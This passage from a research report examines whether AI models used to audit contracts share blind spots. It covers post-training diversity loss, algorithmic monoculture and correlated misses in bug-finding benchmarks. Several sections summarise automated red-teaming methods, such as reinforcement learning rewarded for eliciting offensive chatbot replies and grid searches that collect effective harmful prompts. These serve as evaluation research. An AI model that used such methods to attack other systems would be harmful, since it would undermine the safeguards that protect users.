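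### Whether a prompt can recover what training removed

A narrow default would matter less if users could ask for something else, but changing how the model answers does not always widen the range of its answers. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without first reasoning step by step, accuracy fell on hard tasks but the lost variety did not return.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable options, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favor one side. During training, they checked which option each model chose by default, whether it would take either side when instructed to, and whether it could recognize which option expressed a given side.

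After fine-tuning on examples, the models soon chose the favored side on nearly every new question. As training continued, they became worse at following instructions to take the other side. The same pattern appeared with DPO and RLHF, and a weaker penalty for drifting from the original model made it worse, as the formula suggests. The models lost this ability later in training when they wrote free-form answers. Some that no longer picked the disfavored option could still argue for it in their own words.

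When a model failed to follow an instruction, it usually also failed to recognize the matching option. In the final Llama models, both abilities had fallen to near zero. A short round of training on recognition questions raised both above 90% on new questions, while the models largely kept their trained default. But the recognition questions resembled the instructions, so part of the recovery may come from practice with similar wording.

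Dierking and colleagues' results suggest that a prompt such as "look for loopholes that benefit the shop" might stop working in an audit if the model's training had been one-sided enough in favoring other findings. The results don't show that current models have lost the ability to find such loopholes when asked. The researchers deliberately trained on a single preference, whereas commercial post-training combines many goals, and recognizing a cultural value is a different task from recognizing a flaw.

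### Do different models have the same ideas?

Similarity between models matters more for shared blind spots than repetition within one model. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reported high levels of both. The researchers chose 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. In the 25 models the paper describes in detail, repeated answers from one model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, where 1 means practically identical embeddings.

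The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a collection of phone cases. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly wrote that it was a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may add little real diversity if their training overlaps.

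Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarities look high only when compared with a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* says the unrelated pairs only give a sense of scale and aren't a matched baseline.

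As a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues used pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% in Jiang and colleagues' data. An effect of about two to three times therefore remains, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

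However, the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so the remaining effect is mainly evidence that individual models repeat themselves. The averages for different models range from 0.71, almost exactly the stricter baseline, to 0.82. This comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians, but it suggests that any effect between some of the models is small.

Counting ideas shows how varied the answers are more clearly than embeddings do. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90% included a river. The next most common ideas were a thief, at 4.5%, and weaving, at 3.3%. The answers were still very concentrated, but they had one dominant idea and many rare ones rather than the two groups in the original description. Time was also among the least varied of the study's twelve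 topics.

In one sample of 750 answers from newer models, many of the rare metaphors came from answers that listed several. Of the 37 different metaphors, 26 appeared only in these lists. Most of the lists came from 5 of the 15 models. Lists may also help in audits, where asking for twenty flaws could reveal some that asking for only the worst would miss.

Neither study shows how varied people's responses would be. Time as a river is an old human metaphor, so human writers might choose it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online participants but suspected that most of the submissions were AI-generated.

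In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures and found that the models tend to express similar content in different words. The researchers also asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were in meaning. These ratings correlated at only 0.42 with embedding similarity, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence.

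The choice of measure can reverse a trend. Qiu and colleagues compared five families of open models released from 2024 to 2026. Different models grew 10% closer together when measured by embeddings, but nearly 10% further apart when measured by sentence matching. Repeated answers from the same model became more alike on most measures. If audits follow this pattern, rerunning one model may reveal fewer new flaws than it used to, while adding a second model might reveal more.

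Preference training seems to reduce that second benefit. Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with another open model, Tülu 3, at matching stages of training. The distance between their answers fell from 0.25 after fine-tuning on examples to 0.17 after preference training, and their answers also became more alike on the sentence-matching measure. This is direct evidence of convergence between models, but the Allen Institute for AI made both, so the result may not hold for models from competing companies.

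### Varied wording, varied ideas and real flaws

Studies of output diversity measure variety in wording or in ideas. A rule audit needs coverage of real flaws, which can be high or low regardless of how varied the wording or ideas are.

| The five answers | Wording | Different ideas | Real flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five phrasings of the problem with "opened" | Varied | 1 | 1 |
| One sentence pattern applied to "opened", the kettle, the bundle, the split order and the game | Uniform | 5 | 5 |
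| Five unrelated complaints, four of them mistaken | Varied | 5 | 1 |

Real models can behave like the model in the top row. In Olmo's Think line, the measured variety of wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 during post-training, while the variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that rewording a prompt could raise embedding diversity without clearly raising the number of ideas.

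None of these studies connects either kind of variety to the share of real flaws a model finds in a rule. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measures show how far answers spread, not which perspectives survive. A model could keep most of its variety and still lose the ability to find the one kind of flaw that matters in a particular contract.

The mathematics results come closest to a test of coverage, because they show how many problems a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. On the school mathematics problems, the starting model was right on 56% of single attempts and the finished Think model on 93%. Over 16 attempts, every model solved between 94% and 97% of the problems. Training made the answers more reliable and narrower but hardly changed what the model could find in repeated attempts.

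One programming test may show a drawback. The Think model solved more problems than the Instruct model on a single attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but fewer over 16 attempts (95.7% against 98.2%). Karouzos and colleagues attribute the lower score over 16 attempts to extra samples that repeated the same solutions. The test has only 164 problems, though, so that gap is about four problems.

Researchers could use the published copies of Olmo 3 from successive training stages to run the missing test of whether training narrows the range of flaws a model finds in rules. They could run each copy many times on contracts with planted flaws, pool its findings, and compare the results before and after every stage. If the share of planted flaws found fell along with the variety of findings, training would be making the model miss real flaws. If that share held steady while false reports disappeared, most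 of the lost variety would have been noise.

Whether training narrows what a model looks for may depend on what the developer rewards. In SocioHack, where the model had to keep finding new loopholes to earn rewards, reinforcement learning modestly raised recall.

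## When does a shared blind spot do harm?

A hundred auditors can all miss the same flaw without anyone losing money. If no customer ever thinks of watching a film and then canceling the order, the problem in the shops' returns policies stays harmless. For a shared blind spot to hurt many institutions at once, five things have to be true:

1. Many institutions rely on the same or similar models.
2. Those models miss the same flaws.
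3. No other check catches the flaws in time.
4. Someone else can find them.
5. The losses then arrive together.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven. Several legal products run on models from the same few suppliers, though their market shares are unknown. Models share many errors on exam questions, but the best evidence that they also do so on written rules is four puzzles that six models all failed. People have found loopholes that models missed. The claims that no other check would catch the flaws and that the losses would happen at the same time are mostly conjecture.

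### A hundred firms with the same flaw

Suppose 100 firms each have the same kind of flaw in a contract. Each firm hires its own reviewer, who has a 40% chance of missing the flaw, independently of the other reviewers. About 40 firms stay exposed. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 5, so the number is usually between 35 and 45 and practically never above 60.

Now suppose all 100 firms share one auditor that misses the flaw 20% of the time. On average 20 firms stay exposed, half as many as before, but there is an 80% chance that none do and a 20% chance that all 100 do.

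Which arrangement is better depends on how the losses add up.

| How losses add up | Average total, independent reviewers | Average total, shared auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Each exposed firm loses 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Each exposed firm loses more as others are exposed, up to 1 if all 100 are | 16 | 20 |
| Only exposed firms beyond the first 50 count | 0.04 | 10 |

The top row fits ordinary disputes, where one firm's trouble is unrelated to another's. The middle row might fit the film trick, since more customers will hear of it if it works in every shop. The shared auditor would then need a miss rate below about 16% to do better than the reviewers. The bottom row fits an insurer that can pay 50 claims but not 100.

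The table leaves out an advantage of independent reviewers. About 60 of them find the flaw, and if one publishes it, the other 40 firms can fix their contracts. When the shared auditor misses the flaw, nobody has anything to publish. The advantage depends on reviewers sharing their findings, and a law firm may well keep them confidential.

The example also assumes that a shared auditor fails everywhere at once. In practice, the firms would run the model separately and get different answers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes a similar problem for classifiers trained on one shared dataset. Some errors come from random choices during training, so training again on the same data can correct them. Others come from gaps in the data. If one case in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a dataset of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none, and then every classifier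 trained on it may fail on that kind. Reducing this chance to below 1% takes about 4,600 cases, however many classifiers are trained.

Their proofs concern learning to classify, and the lower bound describes a worst case, but the distinction still matters for audits. If a model misses a flaw only in some samples, the firms' misses will scatter much as the reviewers' did, whereas all 100 firms will miss the flaw together if the model has never learned of the relevant statute.

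### Can a more accurate tool make everyone worse off?

In the top row of the table, sharing the better auditor halves the losses. But Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that sharing a more accurate tool can make results worse, even on average.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from the same list, even if a mistake put that candidate there. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm chooses from an independent ranking.

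For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. A firm's own ranking puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire. (It uses the Mallows model, one of the types of ranking error in the paper, in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. The factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and about 2.17 for the algorithm.)

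| | Competitor uses its own ranking | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Whatever its competitor does, a firm gains by switching to the algorithm. But when both switch, each gets 6.18 instead of 6.21.

The general proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose competitor uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. Both firms would do better if each used its own evaluator, because a less accurate competitor more often leaves the best candidate behind. If the algorithm is then made slightly more accurate, each firm has a strict reason to adopt it, but both are still worse off than if they had used their own evaluators.

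The proof needs two conditions. First, a firm must benefit when its competitor is less accurate. Second, a fresh opinion must be worth having, meaning that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is on average better than the second name on the same list. These conditions don't always hold, and under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference.

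The loss can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms where the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They can also construct cases where a positive total becomes negative, if a bad hire can cost more than it brings in. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved a limit for a broader version of the model in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. If no candidate has a negative value and the advice orders any two candidates correctly more often than not, the best possible total is at most twice what firms get when each pursues its own interest. There is no such limit if the advice can be arbitrarily biased.

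### How far hiring resembles a rule audit

*LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) applies the hiring result to legal institutions by analogy, and warns that a system which improves one institution's decisions could make decisions worse across the whole network. The analogy is weak for rule audits. The harm in the hiring model occurs because two firms can't hire the same person, but one firm's repair of a flaw doesn't stop another firm from repairing the same flaw. Unless the firms are linked in some other way, a shared auditor with a lower miss rate leaves fewer of them exposed on average.

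Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture in hiring, but the reasons only partly apply to rule audits. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that when the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. They contrast this with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Rule audits are more like the awards, because all 100 firms can be exposed.

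One of Hedden and Raghavan's arguments against monoculture doesn't depend on jobs being scarce. They simulated people who repeatedly chose between two options with unknown success rates and always took the one with the better record. When everyone saw the same record, a few unlucky early results could make them all abandon the better option. Separate groups with their own records made this mistake less often. Similarly, if reviewers everywhere learn from one record that checking pre-orders rarely turns up a flaw, they may all stop checking them. Hedden and Raghavan add that a little randomness or variety among users can prevent this.

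They also show that a shared tool can keep the benefits of variety by combining many opinions. In their hiring simulations, firms did best when they all used the average of many independent rankings, slightly better than when each used its own. A shared auditor could likewise pool findings from several models and people, though someone would have to pay for them all and check the results.

Firms might also avoid a shared auditor without outside pressure. In the middle row of the losses table, a firm that shares the auditor with the other 99 has an average loss of 0.20. Hiring its own, less accurate reviewer would cut this to about 0.08, because the firm would less often be exposed at the same time as everyone else. It has no such incentive when the extra losses fall on others, such as customers who go unpaid because an insurer runs out of money. Each firm then sees only that the shared auditor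 misses fewer flaws.

### When one model drafts a rule and then checks it

Using the same model to draft and audit a document can weaken the audit, even within one institution. In the earlier example of a contract with 100 flaws, a model finds 80% of the 60 easy flaws and 5% of the 40 hard ones, for a recall of 50%. Suppose the same model drafts the contract and avoids each flaw as often as it would have found it. The draft then contains about 12 easy flaws and 38 hard ones. A fresh audit by the model finds about 11.5 of these 50, so its recall on its own draft is 23%.

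SocioHack provides some related evidence. Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to critique loophole strategies it had written. It flagged only 37% as exploitative on average, and the rate varied widely between rule systems. It was reliable when a strategy involved openly legal or ethical language. It did worst on procedural ambiguity, such as doubt about when a deadline starts, and on interactions between institutions, such as a shop's refund rules combined with a card company's.

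An audit is harder because the model must first find the flaw. A model can also understand exactly how a trick works and still consider it fair, so the 37% isn't a recall rate for flaws. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of the same strategies another model or a person would have flagged, so the result doesn't show that a model is worse at checking its own work than a different model would be.

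In SocioHack, many of the rules that Gemini 3 Flash wrote to close loopholes banned the visible wording of a strategy but left its mechanism intact. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, the trained model kept using the same loopholes, described in language that fit the new rules. If Gemini had then audited its own repairs, it might have missed the same flaws again and approved the rules.

### Were human reviewers ever independent?

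The hundred-firm example treats reviewers as independent, which makes them look better than they are. Many firms use standard forms, and lawyers have similar training. Hedden and Raghavan make the same point about hiring, where managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent.

Suppose lawyers learn to overlook a quarter of flaws, so reviewers miss those 90% of the time and the rest about 23% of the time. Their average miss rate is still 40%, but for one flaw in four, about 90 of the 100 firms now stay exposed. If a firm's loss grows with the number of others exposed, the reviewers' total loss rises from 16 to about 24, which is worse than the shared auditor's 20.

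The case against a shared model depends on whether it makes reviewers more alike than they already were. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that language models made substantially more similar choices than people did when neither had an incentive to coordinate. That supports the worry, but the experiment measured agreement in simple games, so it doesn't show whether lawyers miss more varied flaws than models do.

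### Would a court fix the problem?

According to the German researchers whom Schneier quotes, courts use interpretation to stop most exploits. But such flaws rarely came to light in the past, and the researchers believe AI could expose more of them. Courts would then face many more exploits, and even a small share that succeeded could matter.

A court can decide what a flawed contract means, but only after the two parties have fallen out and paid for lawyers. Roy Choudhury and colleagues list real cases, including one over a contract that gave a party "fifteen (30)" days to fix a breach.

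Courts may not remain an independent check if judges use the same models. A judge who asks a model for the ordinary meaning of "delivery" could get an answer based on the same assumption that caused the auditor to miss the flaw. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) discusses using AI to interpret contracts and says courts need training to evaluate what models produce. It also argues that AI doesn't obviously add error to an already imperfect system. That may be true on average, but judges and auditors could still now be making the same mistakes.

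### Do attackers have the same blind spot?

If attackers use the same models as auditors, they might overlook the same flaws. The shared blind spot protects the institution if the models have no chance of finding a flaw, but much less if they have a low chance, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Suppose a contract still has 20 flaws after an audit, and the model has a 5% chance of finding each one in a single run. An attacker who runs the model once has a 64% chance of finding at least one flaw. The firm would need about 66 runs for an even chance of finding all 20.

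An attacker can also learn from whether an attempt works, as when a customer tries a trick and soon sees whether the refund arrives. In SocioHack, training on simulated outcomes raised Qwen's recall of loopholes in the real regulations from 54% to 61%. Adapting the search without training the model didn't help. Repeatedly combining and rewriting the best plans matched 53% of the loopholes, and prompting the model again after each loophole was closed matched 43%.

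Training has a modest advantage, which did not appear on planted loopholes. On those, the best of the other methods did equally well in realistic settings and better in invented ones (61% against 52%). The outcomes were also simulated by another language model, so the experiment can't show how much an attacker would learn from real ones.

People are a clearer threat because they can notice flaws that models miss. The loopholes in SocioHack's real regulations were already public, so people had noticed even the 39% that the trained model missed, although they had far longer to look. Wardas (2025) found that older models given the full text of legal sources were still substantially worse than lawyers at judging whether clauses in German employment contracts were valid. Current models may have closed that gap.

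Attackers can also use other kinds of software, or wait for a better model. A firm may audit a contract once and use it for ten years, while an attacker can try each new model on it. Shapiro (2026) warns in *Posting Through the Singularity* that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. The same machines could help the firm, but only if it audits the contract again.

### Would the losses really arrive together?

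Software attacks can hit thousands of computers within hours, but legal exploits are usually slower because someone has to place an order, sign a contract or file a claim, and the other side can object. If the first shop loses money on films in March, the other 99 may change their policies by April. The shared blind spot would then cost each shop little.

If a court decides that a standard clause is invalid, every firm that uses it may face the same problem on the same day. If the same language model had audited all their contracts and approved the clause, some firms would have lost a chance to change it before the ruling, although the audits didn't cause the firms to share the clause.

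Losses could also build up over time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) argues that most research on monoculture looks at one-off decisions. In financial markets, similar AI agents respond to prices that their own trades have changed, so their errors can compound. Contracts have a weaker version of this problem if drafters copy clauses that passed earlier audits. A clause with an overlooked flaw would then spread because each new audit would approve it. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

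### Adding an audit or replacing a reviewer

A model whose misses correlate with a reviewer's can still reduce risk if the reviewer keeps checking too. In the hundred-firm example, suppose the firms keep their reviewers, who miss 40% of flaws, and add the shared auditor, which misses 20%. If the reviewers' misses are independent of the auditor's, about 40 firms stay exposed when the auditor misses a flaw, which happens one time in five, and none otherwise. On average, 8 firms stay exposed. If reviewers instead miss 60% of the flaws that the auditor misses, the average is 12. Both results are better than the average of 40 with reviewers alone or 20 with the shared auditor alone.

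The benefit shrinks if people rely on the model and read less carefully. If reviewers stop reading the contracts, all 100 firms are again exposed one time in five. A weaker model could raise even the average number of exposed firms. If it misses half of the flaws and reviewers miss more than 80% of those, more than 40 firms stay exposed on average.

Some lawyers already trust AI output without checking it. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) cites a tracker that by April 2026 had counted 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations. These incidents involved 509 attorneys, 803 people representing themselves and 16 judges. The courts could catch these errors because anyone can look up a citation and see that the case doesn't exist, but when an audit overlooks a flaw, a later reader has nothing to look up.

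## What has red-teaming research learned about coverage?

In red-teaming, a person or a model searches for inputs that make an AI system fail, for example by revealing private data or giving dangerous instructions. As in a rule audit, nobody has a complete list of the failures to be found. Red-teamers learned early that a long list of successful attacks can be one failure reworded many times, so they had to measure coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible failures a search has reached.

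In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag offensive replies. Without special training, the question-writing model produced 500,000 questions, 3.7% of which drew an offensive reply. The model was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded offensive replies. With the weakest penalty for drifting from the original model, the success rate rose to over 40%, but the questions became repetitive, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

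### Four measures of coverage

Red-teaming researchers mostly measure coverage in four ways. The table applies each one to findings about the shop's returns policy.

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Categories reached | The findings include an ambiguity, a gap and a loophole, so three of the five kinds of flaw | Flaws that fit no category, and further flaws in a category already reached |
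| Distance between meanings | The findings about the kettle and the film are far apart | Whether the findings are real, since mistaken complaints can be even further apart |
| Number of clusters | The findings form two groups, on physical and digital goods | A rare flaw that ends up in a large group |
| New findings per extra attempt | The tenth run adds one finding to the pooled list | Flaws that no run will ever report |

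Researchers can make the distance measure more useful by applying it only to successful attacks. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) measured variety among the questions whose replies exceeded each of several toxicity thresholds.

Clusters help mainly when someone reads them. Perez and colleagues sorted the questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 clusters to see why the chatbot failed. They chose the number 100 themselves, so it doesn't measure how many kinds of failure there were.

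Counting categories is the only one of the four that can show where a search has found nothing, because the empty categories are visible. But the score depends on the list of categories, and it doesn't drop when a search misses a failure that isn't on the list. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that coarse categories can leave out infrequent edge cases.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem, the "threat-model coverage gap". A threat model is a set of assumptions about who might cause a failure and how. The gap is the difference between the people those assumptions describe and the people who use the system. The paper compares this to medical trials that excluded women. Such a trial can be sound and still provide no evidence about half of the patients, and the failure stays hidden until someone examines the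 procedure from outside.

### Rewarding variety

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* added a reward for questions unlike the red-teaming model's earlier ones, to keep it from repeating itself. It reported wider coverage without making the attacks less successful. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first generated many different goals, each with its own criteria for success. It then used reinforcement learning to train the red-teamer to meet whichever goal it received, so the red-teamer couldn't earn the reward for one goal by repeating a trick that worked for another.

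Each method still limits coverage, but at a different point. A novelty reward depends on how the developer measures novelty, and if that measure is based on wording, a model could satisfy it by rephrasing. With separate goals, variety depends on the first step, which generates them. If that step never generates a goal about goods that customers buy before release, training in the second step can't make up for the omission.

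### Keeping the best example in every cell

Quality-diversity search sets out the variety it wants in a grid. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used ten types of risk and ten styles of attack, which gives 100 cells. Each cell keeps the most effective example found so far. The search works as follows:

1. Fill some cells with first attempts.
2. Pick an existing example at random and choose a different cell for the next attempt, favoring cells whose examples are weak.
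3. Have a language model rewrite the example to fit the chosen cell, and discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
4. Try the new example on the system under test.
5. Have a judge, also a language model, compare the system's reply with the reply to the cell's current example, and keep whichever example drew the more harmful reply.
6. Return to step 2.

Choosing the cell in advance matters because the rewriting model might otherwise neglect entire categories. Starting from an existing example matters too, since an idea that works in one cell may work in another after small changes. The search did worse when it had to ignore earlier examples, and also when it could rewrite examples only within their own cells.

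After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the examples in the grid worked against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% worked against two other small models. So within the grid, the search largely avoided the trade-off between success and variety that Perez and colleagues had found.

A rule audit could use a grid of the type of flaw by who gains from it. Here is one for the returns policy.

| Type of flaw | The shop gains | The customer gains |
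|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The shop treats a cut shipping carton as an "opened" item | The customer counts the 14 days from the last parcel of a split order |
| Contradiction | The shop cites the ban on returns and keeps the money for the kettle | The customer cites the right to cancel and keeps the kettle |
| Gap | A bundle's download code starts the 14 days before the console arrives | The customer uses the download code and returns the sealed console |
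| Unlawful term | The policy has no exception for faulty goods | Empty |
| Loophole | A game unlocks after the 14 days have run out | The customer watches a film and cancels |

The original list of seven flaws didn't include the case of a customer who uses the code and returns the console. A search could find it by starting from the film trick and asking what a similar trick would look like where the policy has no rule. The empty cell, for unlawful terms that favor the customer, is harder to interpret. Consumer law mostly sets minimum rights, so there may be no such terms, but the grid doesn't distinguish a cell that is impossible to fill from one that nobody has filled yet.

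Keeping only one example per cell also suits an audit poorly. The split order can be ambiguous in the shop's favor too, and a shop repairing its policy needs to know about both that ambiguity and the carton. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps several examples in each cell, which in one test produced 10,418 different examples instead of 100.

The policy also doesn't specify who receives a refund. A thief who takes a parcel from a doorstep might be able to return it unopened for cash. Neither the shop nor the customer gains from that, so a search that fills all ten cells could still miss it. A column for outsiders would help, but someone would first have to think of including them.

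### Instructions set limits too

People who write red-teaming instructions decide what testers look for, often without meaning to. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods. Some had instructions to look for any bad behavior, while others named a single risk and listed its subtypes.

The researchers then made 45 versions of five real sets of instructions, changing the risk and how precisely the text described it. A language model followed each version to attack five other models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions that gave examples also led to more successful attacks, and those that defined the harm led to fewer. The results for examples and definitions are less certain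 because these features came from the five original texts, which also differed in other ways.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is a design decision, because the instructions given to red-teamers limit which harms they can find. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, since it measured how many attacks succeeded, not whether different instructions uncovered different failures.

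### People and automated red teams

Comparisons between people and automated red-teamers have the same limitation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attempts succeeded more often than human ones on most of the same challenges, especially those that called for systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that needed creative reasoning. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reported that, on one open model from OpenAI, its automated search also found more categories of failure than manual testing did.

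*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* objects that conclusions like these accept the benchmark's framing. If the designers set the challenges in advance, a person gets no credit for noticing a failure the designers never considered.

Perez and colleagues suggest that people and models focus on different failures when they red-team a chatbot. Of the questions that human adversaries wrote, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model's questions before reinforcement learning and at most 19% after it. This is only a hint, because the percentages describe the questions, and two very different questions can expose the same weakness.

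None of these studies counts how many failures people and automated systems both found, or how many only one of the two found. Combining results across studies wouldn't easily provide these counts, because red-teaming has no standard definition of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out.

### Do models report the same software bugs?

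Software provides better evidence on overlap because programmers can often confirm a bug by running the program. The largest study is by Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*. They took copies of 20 open-source projects from the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten recent models then searched the old copies for bugs.

No model found more than 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of those bugs. But a panel of language models judged that 84% of a sample of the other reports described real bugs.

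The models tended to find the same bugs. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and checked how often other models found each of the maintainers' bugs. Another model found a bug 87% of the time when all nine runs had found it, and 5% of the time when none had. If the models overlapped only because they look for the same types of bug, the figure would have stayed between 12% and 17% however many runs had found the bug.

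The models also differed from the maintainers in the types of bug they found. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the models' reports but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Code that forgot to handle one of several supported kinds of input made up 8% of the reports and 18% of the fixes. Older models had similar trouble with omissions in contracts. But the models were more likely than maintainers to report code that failed on an empty list or a zero, which is also a missing case. They may be better at checking for standard omissions than at noticing ones that depend on a program's purpose.

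However, the maintainers fixed the bugs that mattered to them rather than auditing their code, so the study doesn't show what a careful human auditor would have found.

*PROBE* also illustrates why a rising curve of new findings is weak evidence that many real flaws remain. One run of GPT-5.6 Luna produced about 2,600 different reports on average, five runs produced 5,689, and ten produced 7,472. The statistical model that best fitted these counts has no upper limit. But a program has a finite number of bugs, so if the curve did keep rising forever, almost all of the later reports would have to be false.

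*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) counts shared misses directly. It tested whether ten small or inexpensive models could find 95 confirmed security flaws when told which files to examine. Each model made four attempts with a short briefing on the code and four without. With the briefing, 21 of the flaws were found by every model, and 11 (12%) were not found by any model in any attempt. If the models' misses had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all ten would have been about 0.03.

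Using different models helped a little. One attempt from each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, while four attempts by the best model found 65. The real share of flaws that every model misses may well be higher, because the test contains only flaws that the researchers' company, AISLE, had already found with its own AI tool. But the strongest models might have found some of the 11 missed flaws.

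Smaller studies of older models had similar results. In Safdar, Mateen and colleagues' *QuiLL* (2025), five models tested on 15 vulnerabilities largely detected the same ones. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025), models tended to fix the same real vulnerabilities, and few fixed one that the others had missed.

Models can also miss bugs by stopping early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that when a file contained nine vulnerabilities, models typically reported three or four. In *PROBE*, agents that searched an entire project in one session found less than 1% of the maintainers' bugs, and dividing the project into small groups of files raised that share about tenfold. A long contract might also need to be divided into small sections for review.

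Duplicate bug reports have become a nuisance for Linux developers. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of enormous duplication on its security mailing list because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. According to the project's documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. Willy Tarreau, a developer quoted in Willison (2026), adds that most reports are now correct and that some duplicates may come from slightly different tools. Duplicates would become more common as reports increased even if the tools worked independently.

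### When a finding has no test

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which models agreed completely about a flaw, but anyone who reads the code can tell the false report from the probably correct one. Five configurations of Claude each examined some small programs five times. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could slip commands into a database query, but the program had no database, and the function in question only wrote the text to a log. In another program, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw and were probably right, although Snyk's own scanner had missed it.

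A contract can't be tested by running it, as code can. For example, whether cutting the tape on a carton counts as opening the item depends on how a court reads the policy, and most such questions never reach a court. A simulated outcome, as in SocioHack, is only a partial substitute for a real one.

Software findings can be open to dispute too. In *PROBE*, one researcher checked 180 reports by hand, confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. *PROBE* also estimates that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years. In *Rainbow Teaming*, people agreed with one another only 83% of the time when judging whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe.

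In a rule audit, this uncertainty affects measurements of both coverage and precision. A grid search on the returns policy would need a judge to decide whether each proposed flaw is real and which one to keep in each cell. If the judge is a language model that treats the meaning of "opened" as obvious, it will reject the finding about the carton, and the search will appear to have found nothing in that cell.

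Auditors can make their findings easier to test by attaching a specific case to each one, such as a customer who cuts the tape on a kettle's carton. Two lawyers can then decide separately whether the shop owes that customer a refund. If they give different answers and can both defend them, their disagreement is evidence that the policy is ambiguous.

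## Can sampling and prompting widen the search?

A flaw that rarely appears in a model's answers may still turn up if the user asks often enough, or in a different way. The table shows how many answers a user needs for a 90% chance of seeing a flaw at least once, and how many false reports those answers would contain if each had three.

| Chance that one answer names the flaw | Answers needed | False reports to check |
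|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 66 |
| 2% | 114 | 342 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 6,906 |
| Zero | No number is enough | No limit |

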